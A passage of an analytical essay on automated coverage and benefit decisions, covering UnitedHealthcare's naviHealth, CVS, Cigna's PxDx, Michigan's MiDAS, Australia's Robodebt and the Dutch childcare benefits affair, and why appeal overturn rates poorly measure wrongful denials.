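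UnitedHealthcare could reply that it had been too lenient in 2019. Its skilled nursing denial rate stayed below CVS's in all four years, and an insurer that denies only 1.4% of requests is barely reviewing them. The Senate staff saw no sign that members needed less care over time, but their evidence mostly compares Medicare Advantage members with people in traditional Medicare. That comparison is weak evidence about whether the people requesting nursing beds in 2022 differed from those in 2019. Reviewers would have to reread a sample of files from both years to find out which denial rate was closer to right.

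### A model that raised denials in testing

Minutes of a UnitedHealthcare committee show that in March 2021 it heard about a model that sorted requests into those it could approve at once and those it set aside for staff. The model sorted them partly by how often the company already denied the service and how much review time an automatic approval would save.

By April, tests of the model had produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate". The committee tentatively approved it in May. Clinicians still issued every denial, as the subcommittee acknowledges in a footnote, but they issued more denials when they used the model.

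The company knew before adoption that the tool raised denials, but that doesn't settle whether it was tuned against patients. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from unfavourable evidence that the first reviewers had missed. If that evidence was real, the new decisions were better than the old ones. This explanation would be more credible if the committee had also checked how often reviewers missed evidence in the patient's favour, but the quoted minutes record no such check.

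### Predicting who would appeal

In December 2022 a group of UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss what machine learning could do for naviHealth. An organiser described the goal as "making the correct decision early in the process" to avoid appeals and reversals. The group talked about collecting better clinical information at the start and using appeal data to identify cases likely to be appealed. The summary of a second meeting, in January 2023, ends with a question for later about whether the company could flag such cases, learn what was driving the appeals, and work out what to do in clinical review "to change the outcome of the appeal".

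The subcommittee found no evidence that UnitedHealthcare ever built the tool. A CVS presentation from March 2020 similarly listed predicting the volume of appeals as a "top priority". CVS collected the data but told investigators that it never put a model into use.

Whether such a tool would be evidence of tuning depends on how the company used its predictions. An insurer could use them to find its mistakes and correct them for everyone. It could also approve requests from patients who were likely to appeal and refuse equally strong requests from others. The second use would be much stronger evidence of tuning than any overturn rate, because none of the innocent explanations for reversals would account for a company sorting patients by their willingness to appeal.

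An insurer that predicted which patients would win on appeal, and approved their claims in advance, would have a lower overturn rate and so appear more accurate. For example, an insurer might issue 1,000 denials, 300 of them wrong. If 100 of the wrongly denied patients appeal and win, and 20 of the rightly denied patients appeal and lose, the overturn rate is 83%. If the insurer instead approves the 100 winners in advance, only the 20 unsuccessful appeals remain and the overturn rate drops to zero, but 200 wrongly denied patients still go without care.

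The emails don't show that anyone proposed this. They do show that UnitedHealthcare staff knew about the pattern by early 2023, because the January summary mentions "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in post-acute care. Seventeen months later the company was still reversing nearly every skilled nursing denial that people appealed. The group knew of at least one innocent explanation, which was that about 15% of naviHealth's requests still arrived through an older portal that was worse at collecting the necessary records. If that was the main cause, the company had identified a fault it could fix, and it is unclear why the reversals continued.

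In April 2022 naviHealth told the staff who took requests by phone, "Do NOT guide providers or give providers answers to the questions." This may have been meant to stop staff from coaching hospitals into the right answers. It would also have kept them from helping hospitals complete honest requests that were missing information.

### Savings at CVS, training at Humana

In an October 2022 presentation covering all its lines of business, CVS estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 inpatient reviews would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, and it attributed $2.5 billion in medical savings to 225,000 denials. That works out to about $76 for each automated approval and $11,000 for each denial. Earlier that year, CVS had shelved a plan to require prior authorization less often because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

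These sums show that managers knew denials saved money when they decided how much care to review, but refusing unnecessary care also saves money, so the sums don't prove that any denial was wrong. Between 2019 and 2022, the number of post-acute requests that CVS put through prior authorization grew by 57.5%, while membership grew by about 40%.

A CVS presentation from November 2019 describes something very close to a decision threshold. The company had tested a model that could approve inpatient requests automatically, and it ran the model at two settings:

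| Setting | "Mistake" rate | Net result for Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize savings | 1.5% | gain of about $3.6 million |
| Maximize automatic approvals | 2.1% | loss of more than $400,000 |

CVS counted an automatic approval as a "mistake" if its staff thought the company should have denied the request. The mistake rate was about ten times as high for post-acute care as for ordinary hospital admissions, and a later presentation suggested automatically approving only 2% of post-acute requests, compared with 12.2% across Medicare Advantage. CVS was scoring the model against its own judgement, so if its earlier reviewers had been too strict, some of these mistakes were correct approvals.

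CVS has a reasonable defence. The model could only approve, so a cautious setting sent more patients to a human reviewer but did not refuse anyone. CVS did not use the model for admissions until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing. The documents are good evidence of how the company thought about the setting, but they do little to show that patients were harmed in those years.

CVS put Post-Acute Analytics, a vendor's system for monitoring nursing patients, into use. In April 2021 a CVS vice president told colleagues that they had about a week to find $19.5 million in Medicare savings for 2022, and the system was one of the measures they proposed. CVS first expected it to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, then raised the forecast to $77.3 million within months. If the system worked, the company planned to set up a medical review team and judge the team partly by how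 much nursing and rehabilitation stays fell. That measure would give the team a reason to shorten stays whatever the software predicted. CVS ended the programme in 2023.

At Humana, the investigators found no evidence that software drove denials, so they focused on training. In sessions in late 2021, more than 100 reviewers heard that long-term care hospitals were a "high-cost intervention". Humana's denial rate for these hospitals was 57.3% in 2019, fell to 39.9% in 2020, when Humana relaxed its rules during the pandemic, and reached 61.4% in 2022, after the training. Most of the 54% increase between 2020 and 2022 was therefore a return to the old level.

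Humana's internal documents are more useful for interpreting appeals. In one training presentation, Humana warned staff that "our star rating is affected by the rate we are overturned" by the outside reviewer. KFF had suggested that insurers might concede appeals to protect their ratings, and Humana was teaching its staff about that incentive. In 2019 a medical director also recommended changes to denial letters because the criteria they cited were the main reason Humana could "uphold a denial on appeal". According to the subcommittee, the new wording stated the criteria accurately, so it may have helped patients understand the decision. But a company can lower its overturn rate by drafting its letters with appeals in mind, without making better decisions.

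### The 1 percent target

The best-known staff target comes from Ross and Herman's reporting for STAT, a health news outlet. In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%, according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database. Case managers who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. One former employee, Lynch, said the company fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork. The company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued that a patient needed longer, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

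UnitedHealth denied using nH Predict for coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company bases them on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. This does not settle whether the target existed or what happened to staff who missed it.

For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. No forecast of human recovery is that precise, so a case manager could meet the target for an individual patient only by fitting the stay to the forecast. In effect, the forecast then sets the discharge date. A better model would reduce the number of patients whose needs differ from the prediction, but the target would still push the remaining ones out on the wrong day.

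The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* entry calls the 1% an "overall" target, which may mean an average over many patients. The more patients the average covers, the less harsh the target would be. If the forecast is right on average and individual stays typically differ from it by eight days, a case manager with 20 patients would land within 1% of the predicted total by chance only about 8% of the time. The company, with 8,500 patients, would do so about 95% of the time without pressing anyone. The target could therefore be a harmless check on the model when applied to the whole company, but close to an order to discharge when a supervisor applies it to one case manager.

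The rule would also make it misleading to test the software by comparing predicted and actual stays. If staff end stays near the predicted date, the two will match whether or not the prediction was right. Anyone who gets both sets of dates in the Minnesota case will also need a separate measure of when patients were ready to leave.

In one case, a naviHealth medical director wrote that a patient named Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria and cited her predicted stay of 16.6 days, according to records that Ross and Herman obtained. The payment denial came two days later. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealthcare, so the case can't establish what UnitedHealthcare's reviewers did. It does show that a physician's signature on a denial doesn't rule out reliance on the program.

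### Cigna's list of diagnoses and tests

Cigna's PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) is a list of tests and treatments, each with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. Software checks every relevant claim against the list, without making any forecast, and flags mismatches. Company doctors then sign the denials in batches. In two months of 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to internal records that ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reviewed. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time.

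Alan Muney, the doctor who led the work on PxDx, explained that reviewing a small claim used to cost more than paying it. Once denying a claim cost almost nothing, Cigna could refuse bills of a few hundred dollars that it had previously paid without review.

A 2014 presentation shows Cigna making that choice for a test of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and sweating. Cigna was paying for every such test. It estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials and save about $2.4 million a year, and it acknowledged that this would "create a negative customer experience", but it added the test anyway. This is much clearer evidence about cause than the UnitedHealthcare figures, because Cigna itself attributed the extra denials in its forecast to a single change. Whether those denials were wrong is a medical question. Muney says the list was meant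 to stop payment for care that patients did not need, and the nerve test may have been unnecessary for some diagnoses.

Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. A company needs such an estimate to staff its appeals office, so the figure alone doesn't prove that Cigna was relying on people not to appeal. Still, Cigna expected very few of these denials to be reviewed on appeal.

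Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who then chaired a House committee, nevertheless cited an overturn rate. She pointed out that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and won about 80% of the time, ProPublica reported. If those figures were at all illustrative, she wrote, PxDx was making people pay for care that their insurance should cover. That is a big assumption, because the figures came from another kind of insurance, with a different review process and an appeal rate four times what Cigna expected for PxDx.

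Cigna said it was "incorrect" that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, that its reviews deny nobody care because they take place after treatment, and that savings go to its clients. In its answer to a class action in California, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. Whether PxDx is called an algorithm matters little here, since a deployer can tune decisions without using a model.

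Judge Dale Drozd let part of that lawsuit proceed in March 2025. He dismissed the claims for denied benefits because none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough facts, but he allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Three plaintiffs could proceed with claims under another part of federal benefits law and under California's unfair competition law. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which proposed that the plaintiffs file for class certification by 29 October. A parallel case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

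### Paying reviewers from the savings

One government programme makes its contractors' incentive public, whereas investigators had to uncover the incentives at these companies. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model is the pilot that expanded prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states in January 2026. CMS pays technology firms a share of the spending that their reviews avert and adjusts the payment based on quality measures. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request, and providers can resubmit refused requests.

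Paying a contractor a share of savings rewards wrongful refusals as much as correct ones unless someone later identifies the wrongful ones, and appeals do this poorly. A contract might pay a firm $2,000 for refusing a $20,000 procedure and take the money back if an appeal succeeds. If appeals ran as they did in Medicare Advantage in 2024, reviewers would reverse about 9% of denials and the firm would keep about 91% of its reward. Random audits could do better, but the penalty would have to be large. If an auditor had a 5% chance of catching a wrongful refusal, the firm would still profit from it on average unless the fine exceeded $38,000 on top of the lost $2,000.

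WISeR may eventually help separate the effect of pay from other causes, because several firms work under the same pay formula. If one firm refuses far more often than the others for similar patients, the formula can't be the whole explanation.

### The senators' questions and UnitedHealth's audit

In their July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued that the inspector general's new figures called into question the company's claims to be reining in prior authorization. They also wrote that the rise in skilled nursing denials from 12.6% to 12.9% would mean thousands more denials a year. That is doubtful, because at the 2022 volume of requests the rise would mean about 800.

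The senators' questions are more useful than their calculations, because the answers would provide a success rate that nobody has for the decisions at the centre of the Minnesota case. They asked how many nursing patients received notices ending their coverage, how many appealed and how many won. They also asked how often UnitedHealthcare cut off patients again after they had won, and how soon. A second notice a few days after a successful appeal would be hard to blame on missing paperwork, because the company would already have the file. The senators also asked about the AI tools in use and any policies since October 2025 to stop them from unduly influencing clinicians. They gave the company until 28 July to answer.

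On 12 November UnitedHealth published an audit of how UnitedHealthcare writes the clinical criteria behind its coverage decisions. The audit found only minor faults but did not examine how staff apply the criteria, according to *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). This omission is serious for nursing and rehabilitation stays, because Medicare sets most of the criteria and the dispute is over how reviewers apply them. A target for length of stay, a four-minute limit per case or a phone script that discourages help could each produce wrongful denials even if the written policy were faultless.

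## Decisions re-examined whether or not anyone appealed

An independent re-review checks the decisions themselves, unlike UnitedHealth's auditors, who read the company's written criteria. A random sample of denials is as likely to include a patient who was too ill to appeal as one whose daughter is a lawyer. Differences in who appeals therefore don't bias the result, and the share of wrong denials in the sample estimates the share among all the denials it was drawn from. The estimate can still be off by chance, which statisticians can quantify, or because the new reviewers make mistakes, which are harder to measure.

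Such a study can't establish intent. A doctor who rereads a file may find that the patient qualified for a nursing bed, but won't learn whether the insurer misread the file, bought faulty software or wrote a rule to save money. Like an appeal record, a sample drawn only from denials also contains no wrongful approvals.

### One week of Medicare Advantage denials

For the 2022 study that produced the 13% figure, HHS OIG collected every denial that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued between 1 and 7 June 2019. It drew 250 prior authorization denials at random and dropped three that were ineligible. The remaining 247 represent about 12,300 denials. OIG sampled a smaller fraction of cases from the insurers with the most denials, to limit their paperwork, and weighted the results to compensate.

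Coding experts checked each denial against the rule the insurer had cited. If the case depended on medical need, a physician also read the records. The denial stood if that physician thought the patient did not need the care. If the physician thought the care was needed, or was unsure, a panel of three discussed the case, and the study counted the denial as wrong only if all three agreed that the patient needed the care. Because this made a denial easier to uphold than to overturn, the estimate of wrong denials is probably a little low.

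By this test 13.3% of the denials were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. That comes to 1,631 wrong denials in the week, or about 85,000 a year if every week was similar. AHIP called the impression misleading because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). Wrong denials would indeed be less than 1% of all requests (13% of 5%), but that figure is little help to a patient deciding how far to trust a denial she has received.

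The appendix to the study describes 30 wrongly denied requests. It also describes 26 bills for care already given that the same insurers wrongly refused to pay in the same week. Sorting both groups by cause gives very different patterns (some cases have two causes):

| Cause | 30 wrongly denied requests | 26 wrongly denied bills |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer applied clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules | 17 | 1 |
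| Insurer demanded unnecessary documents | 9 | 0 |
| Insurer misjudged whether the case met Medicare's criteria | 9 | 1 |
| Insurer misapplied its own rule | 0 | 3 |
| Employee made a mistake in manual review | 1 | 8 |
| Computer system made an error | 0 | 16 |

HHS OIG warns that the numbers are too small to generalize these causes to all denials. Still, the refused bills seem to result mostly from model error and carelessness. For example, one insurer's system picked the wrong taxpayer number for a provider that had several, instead of sending the claim to staff as it should have. The insurer found the fault only after OIG asked about the case, and said it might have affected 163 other claims.

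In 17 of the 30 wrongly denied requests, the insurer had applied a criterion of its own rather than made a slip of this kind. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. An employee who correctly follows that rule will also refuse the next similar patient. The deployer controls its clinical criteria, so these denials are better evidence of deployer tuning than any overturn rate.

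The 13% doesn't prove that insurers meant to refuse covered care, because part of it reflects differences between insurers' criteria and Medicare's rules. CMS officials told HHS OIG that insurers could add criteria if these were evidence-based and did not contradict Medicare's rules, but the written guidance was so vague that OIG could not tell whether some denials based on added criteria were allowed. The stricter federal coverage rules of January 2024 should have settled much of this disagreement, so a repeat of the study would be easier to interpret.

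The nine cases of unnecessary paperwork weaken the industry's usual explanation for reversals. One insurer refused Botox injections for a patient's incontinence, saying it lacked records of earlier treatment, although those records had arrived with the request. This denial would appear in an appeal file as "missing information", and a researcher who took that label at face value would blame the doctor's office.

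### How many unappealed denials were wrong

In 2019, while 13% of denials were wrong by the inspector general's test, insurers overturned about 80% of those that people appealed. The two figures fit together because they describe different groups, but the sources also differ in other ways:

| | HHS OIG's sample | Insurers' appeal records |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One week in June 2019 | Whole years |
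| Insurers | 15, with nearly 80% of members | Nearly all |
| What counts as wrong | The request met Medicare's coverage rules | The insurer or an outside reviewer changed the decision |
| Evidence | Records the insurer supplied about three months later | The original file plus anything added on appeal |
| Partial approvals | Judged on whether the request met the rules | Counted as overturned |

HHS OIG also excluded benefits that traditional Medicare does not offer. None of these differences is likely to explain the gap between 13% and 80%, but they make any calculation that combines the two sources less precise.

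With that caution, the sample can be used to estimate how many unappealed denials were wrong. In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of denials and won about 80% of the time, so about 6% of all denials were reversed. If all the reversed denials were wrong, subtracting that 6% from 13.3% leaves wrong denials that were never appealed, equal to 7.3% of all denials. Since nobody appealed 92.5% of denials, about 8% of the unappealed ones would have been wrong.

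The inspector general found that only 2.8% of denials were both wrong by the reviewers' test and reversed within three months, most of them on appeal. Subtracting 2.8% instead of 6% raises the estimated share of unappealed denials that were wrong to about 11%. Using the ends of the margin of error for the 13.3% widens the range to 3–18%.

Taken at face value, the gap between 6% and 2.8% means that the inspector general's doctors would have upheld most of the denials that insurers reversed. Possible explanations are that documents arrived late, that insurers conceded cases to protect their ratings, or that the doctors were too strict. But the 2.8% is based on about nine cases, and its margin of error runs from 1.4% to 5.7%, so most of the gap could be due to chance.

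These figures also give a rough estimate of how much more likely people were to appeal if they had been wrongly denied. If every reversal was deserved, about 45% of wrongly denied people appealed, compared with under 2% of the rightly denied, a ratio of 26. If only the 2.8% were deserved, the ratio falls to about 4. Either way, most wrongly denied people did not appeal. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong denial that someone appealed, but 21 of the 30 wrong denials were still in force when the inspector general asked for the files.

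Four of the 30 were requests for inpatient rehabilitation, and insurers had reversed only one of them. In all four, the physicians thought that the cheaper care the insurer considered adequate, such as a nursing facility or therapy at home, would not meet the patient's needs, or that the patient plainly met the criteria for inpatient rehabilitation. Four cases are far too few to calculate a rate, but they show why an investigator should not assume that a rehabilitation denial was right because it was never reversed.

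### Michigan's computer-made fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually rechecked nearly everyone its software had accused, which also removes the sampling error. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, issued fraud findings automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. It searched for claims where the worker's information did not match the employer's. It then produced a fraud finding "without any human intervention", the lawyer Steve Gray told Michigan Public (2015).

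Claimants who later sued described how it reached these findings. The system spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned about $460 every week, including the seven weeks for which she claimed benefits. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking. If the person didn't reply, the system treated that as grounds for finding fraud.

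Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) describes a woman named Colvin who collected benefits in 2013 after a cleaning company let her go. She was eligible, but she received a letter saying that she had committed fraud and owed more than $13,000. Penalties reached four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

The agency found more than 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, over five times its yearly average. If the old average was close to the true number, roughly four in five of the new findings were false. The jump was only a warning sign, because the old system may have missed a good deal of fraud. But the agency could see it in its own totals without waiting for appeals.

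Three reviews then put figures on the errors:

| Findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Made with some staff involvement | About half of a batch of 28,000 | 44% to 47.5% |
| All cases in which the accused person had not appealed | More than 62,000 | 70% |

The first review cleared people in 20,965 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The figures for the second batch come from a May 2017 progress report. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) put the share at 47.5%, while the Associated Press (2017) reported 44%. The last row is the agency's final result, from WKAR (2017). Its total exceeds the 53,633 cases that Michigan Public's *State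 review* (2016) gave for the whole period, so the agency presumably widened the review later.

Staff may have halved the error rate, but we can't tell from the first two rows, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. The cases that reached an employee could have been stronger from the start. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the findings were wrong. Involving a person is clearly not enough if she starts from the same bad data and the same presumption of guilt.

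The final review covered only people who had not appealed. The state had wrongly accused 70% of them, whereas about 10% of unappealed Medicare Advantage denials were wrong. Failing to appeal is therefore poor evidence that a person accepts a decision as correct. The published results leave out people who did appeal, so they give no overturn rate for the same period to compare with the 70%.

Knowing that the findings were wrong still leaves the question of what kind of fault produced them. MiDAS had several:

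| Flaw | Kind of fault | Who could have fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Data failed to transfer into the new system | Coding | Programmers |
| Wages spread evenly over the quarter | Policy, written into the software | Agency |
| Silence treated as grounds for a fraud finding | Policy, written into the software | Agency |
| No employee checked the finding | Policy | Agency |
| Penalty of four times the overpayment | Law | State legislature |

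The *Detroit Free Press* obtained records that contain evidence of the coding fault. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that, because of a major glitch in importing data, the $47 million system often accused people without having all the information it needed. The glitch could have caused these accusations without anyone intending them. The agency's leaders also could not lower the penalty on their own, an official explained in a news report archived by the AI Incident Database.

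The other flaws were choices. A system that lacks half of a person's records could refer the claim to an employee to look for them, or leave the claim alone. This one was set up to accuse, so a coding fault that might have caused delays led to false accusations instead. We can't use a count of reversed findings to divide the blame between the missing data and the decision to act without it, because most of the errors probably would not have happened without both.

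Gray, who had helped to expose the scandal as an advocate for claimants, became the agency's director in 2019. He told Bridge Michigan that the low share of unemployed people receiving benefits "was baked into the system". That share had fallen from 40% to 27% by 2019. But the state had tightened eligibility by law two years before MiDAS started, so it is unclear how much of the fall the software caused. His remark is still useful as the judgement of a former opponent who had access to the agency's files.

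Michigan refunded $20.8 million after the final review and handed fraud decisions back to employees. In January 2024 a court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar averaging rule on a much larger scale, and what its officials knew is far better documented. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over the period worked and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. People had to explain any difference, and the department issued a debt to anyone who could not or did not answer. According to Beach (2026), the judge who approved their compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth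 of Australia*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

A simplified example shows how the rule creates a false debt. Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of the year, receives benefits and truthfully reports no earnings. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight for the second half. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which the system spreads over 26 fortnights as A$1,000 each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have received A$450 too much in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. The department demands A$5,850 that she does not owe.

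Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income. But people mostly claim benefits when they earn little, so averaging counts some of their pay from months they worked as income in months they didn't. Its errors will therefore tend to go against claimants, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

The department had tested the method before the launch, in what amounted to a small re-review with no appellants. In 2014 its staff compared averaged debts with debts that employees had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the findings of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. The 95% is less damning than it looks, because it includes debts that were too low and perhaps some that were only slightly off, but it was still a clear sign that the method did not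 work.

In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, also warned officials that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said the way the government assessed income would not change. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

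The Royal Commission found that one senior official had engaged in deliberate conduct designed to mislead Cabinet, but it could not conclude that two more junior officials who had helped change the wording meant to mislead anyone. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He had seen the February memo but did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. Morrison has rejected the findings against him. Recalculating the debts could not have revealed these differences, because all of these people helped to produce the same wrong demands.

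### Why losing in the tribunal changed nothing

People who received these debts could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which from 2016 repeatedly ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. Shorten, the minister who dealt with the aftermath under a new government, cited 424 tribunal cases in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Even if the department lost all of them, that is about one loss for every thousand people who received an unlawful debt. An analyst using only appeal records could have proved an error rate of about 0.1%, although every debt based solely on averaging was unlawful.

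The tribunal's reasons mattered far more than how often it reversed decisions. An ordinary reversal concerns one person's facts, such as a lost payslip, but a ruling that the method has no basis in law applies to everyone whose debt came from that method. The first well-reasoned ruling against the scheme should have been enough to stop it or send the question to a higher court.

The department accepted the loss in each case and kept averaging for everybody else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, and each one bound the department only in that case. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. An appeal to the second level would have made the case public and could have led to a court ruling that the department had to follow in every case. Conceding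 can therefore protect a policy as well as a single decision. The Minnesota plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of a similar tactic.

Knowledge of the rulings also did not spread within the department. A senior official who had run its internal reviews admitted to the inquiry that she had never read a key 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). If the head of reviews doesn't read the tribunal's decisions, a pattern of losses can continue for years without anyone deciding to ignore it. This is a weak excuse for the department as a whole. The commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by early 2017, and that ministers responded by attacking critics in the media while the scheme ran for nearly three more years.

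The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the department bring rulings with significant legal issues to the attention of senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on social security. Both measures would give one good ruling more influence than many reversals that go unnoticed.

The compensation case, which the government had settled for A$112 million in 2021, also reopened because of documents from the inquiry. Victims argued that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more in compensation, or up to A$548.5 million including legal and administrative costs. Beach approved the settlement in June 2026 and thought the case against the officials was stronger for the years after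 2017. Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on what the officials knew.

The settlement's categories show that a debt can have an unlawful basis even when the person owes money. Some people received an unlawful averaged debt, but when the department recalculated it properly, it found that they owed at least as much as it had collected. Others answered the first letter with real payslips and received a debt based on those, and they get no compensation. Anyone re-reviewing these decisions therefore has to specify whether "wrong" means that the debt had an unlawful basis or that the person owed nothing. The 433,000 figure is for unlawful debts, and the number of people who owed nothing at all is smaller.

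### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Robodebt's victims tended to win when they reached the tribunal. In the Netherlands, thousands of parents appealed against ruinous demands to repay childcare benefits, but for years the courts upheld the rule behind those demands.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance, and parents had to pay the rest of the cost themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A family that had childcare costs of €12,000, received €10,000 and could document payments of €11,700 would have had to repay the full €10,000. A proportionate rule would have reduced the allowance by the missing 2.5%, or €250.

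The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, held that the law required this. Lower courts generally followed it, so a parent who admitted that €300 was missing had little chance of winning, however harsh the result. On 23 October 2019 the Council changed its interpretation of the same legal text and ruled that the authority could set a proportionate amount. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the parents had suffered unprecedented injustice and faulted the administrative courts along with the government and parliament. The cabinet resigned the following month. The Council of State later acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

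An overturn rate from before October 2019 would have made the tax authority look accurate because the courts shared its interpretation of the rule. A random re-review would have done no better if the reviewers had used the courts' interpretation. They would have reopened a file, found the missing €300 and approved the demand for €10,000. A low overturn rate therefore doesn't clear a deployer unless the people hearing the appeals are free to question the rule as well as its application.

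The affair is also well known for an algorithm, a risk-scoring model that the tax authority used to choose which applications its staff should check. For a time the model took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch national, which the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 to be unlawful and discriminatory. The model did not calculate what parents owed, though its notoriety makes it easy to blame. In some investigations it played no part, because officials stopped payments to every parent who used a childcare agency they suspected of fraud.

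An invented example shows the two effects separately. Suppose the model selects 10% of foreign parents and 5% of Dutch parents for a check, and 40% of checks in both groups find a small gap in the records. Under the all-or-nothing rule, each gap found costs the parent €10,000, so the average cost per applicant is €400 for foreign parents and €200 for Dutch parents. Under the proportionate rule, each gap found costs €250, so the averages are €10 and €5.

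Correcting the model would have removed the difference in how often Dutch and foreign parents were checked, but both groups would still have faced bills of €10,000. If the rule had been corrected instead, every bill would have fallen by 97.5%, though foreign parents would still have faced twice as many checks. Appeals were badly suited to finding either fault because the courts had already endorsed the rule, and a parent appealing her own bill could not see how often the model had not selected other people for checks.

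## Why few people appeal and what appeals leave uncorrected

Thousands of Dutch parents fought their bills in court, but Medicare Advantage members appeal only about one denial in nine. The best recent evidence on why people don't appeal comes from younger adults with private insurance. The survey firm SSRS interviewed 4,589 of them between July and October 2025 for the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*. One in five said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor had recommended for them or a relative. About half of those people appealed.

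AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026) reports that, among people who did not appeal a prior authorization denial, 43% doubted that an appeal would make a difference, 34% were unsure they had the right to appeal, and 32% did not know whom to contact. I calculate from the survey's totals that this group includes only about 300 people, so chance alone could move each figure by five or six percentage points. Response rates were also low, from 1.5% to 14.4% depending on how SSRS contacted people, according to Commonwealth Fund's *New Survey* (2026).

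WESA's *Most U.S. adults don't know they can fight insurance denials* (2024) reported that the same foundation's 2024 survey had found fewer people contesting denials and bills, mostly because they did not know they could. That survey also covered billing problems, so the two surveys do not show a trend.

An appeal rate of one half is far higher than any in insurers' records. People probably forget small denials they did nothing about, and they may count things as appeals that the insurer does not. One man in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, whose insurer had stopped covering therapy after shoulder surgery, planned to "appeal" by asking his therapist to reword the request and resend it. An insurer would probably log that as a new request.

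The reasons people don't appeal affect how overturn rates should be interpreted. If half of all denied patients don't know how to appeal, and their cases are as strong as everyone else's, the appeal rate halves but the overturn rate stays the same. Not knowing how to appeal can therefore explain the low appeal rate but not the high overturn rate. People's choices about whether to appeal raise the overturn rate only if they or their doctors have some idea which denials are wrong. The 43% who expected to lose may have had such an idea, or they may just have distrusted the insurer.

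Patients have some reason to doubt their right to appeal. Most private plans must reconsider a denial when a patient asks, but federal rules limit outside review to disputes over medical necessity. The Commonwealth Fund cites a study in which only 5% of denials were based on medical necessity. The process confuses professionals too. In Truthout's *Health Insurers Have Made It So Complicated to Appeal Denials*, a health reporter with more than 40 years' experience describes trying to build an appeals guide for ProPublica. The reporter consulted more than 50 experts, patients and others, and nearly all of them thought the guide was a great idea but almost impossible to create.

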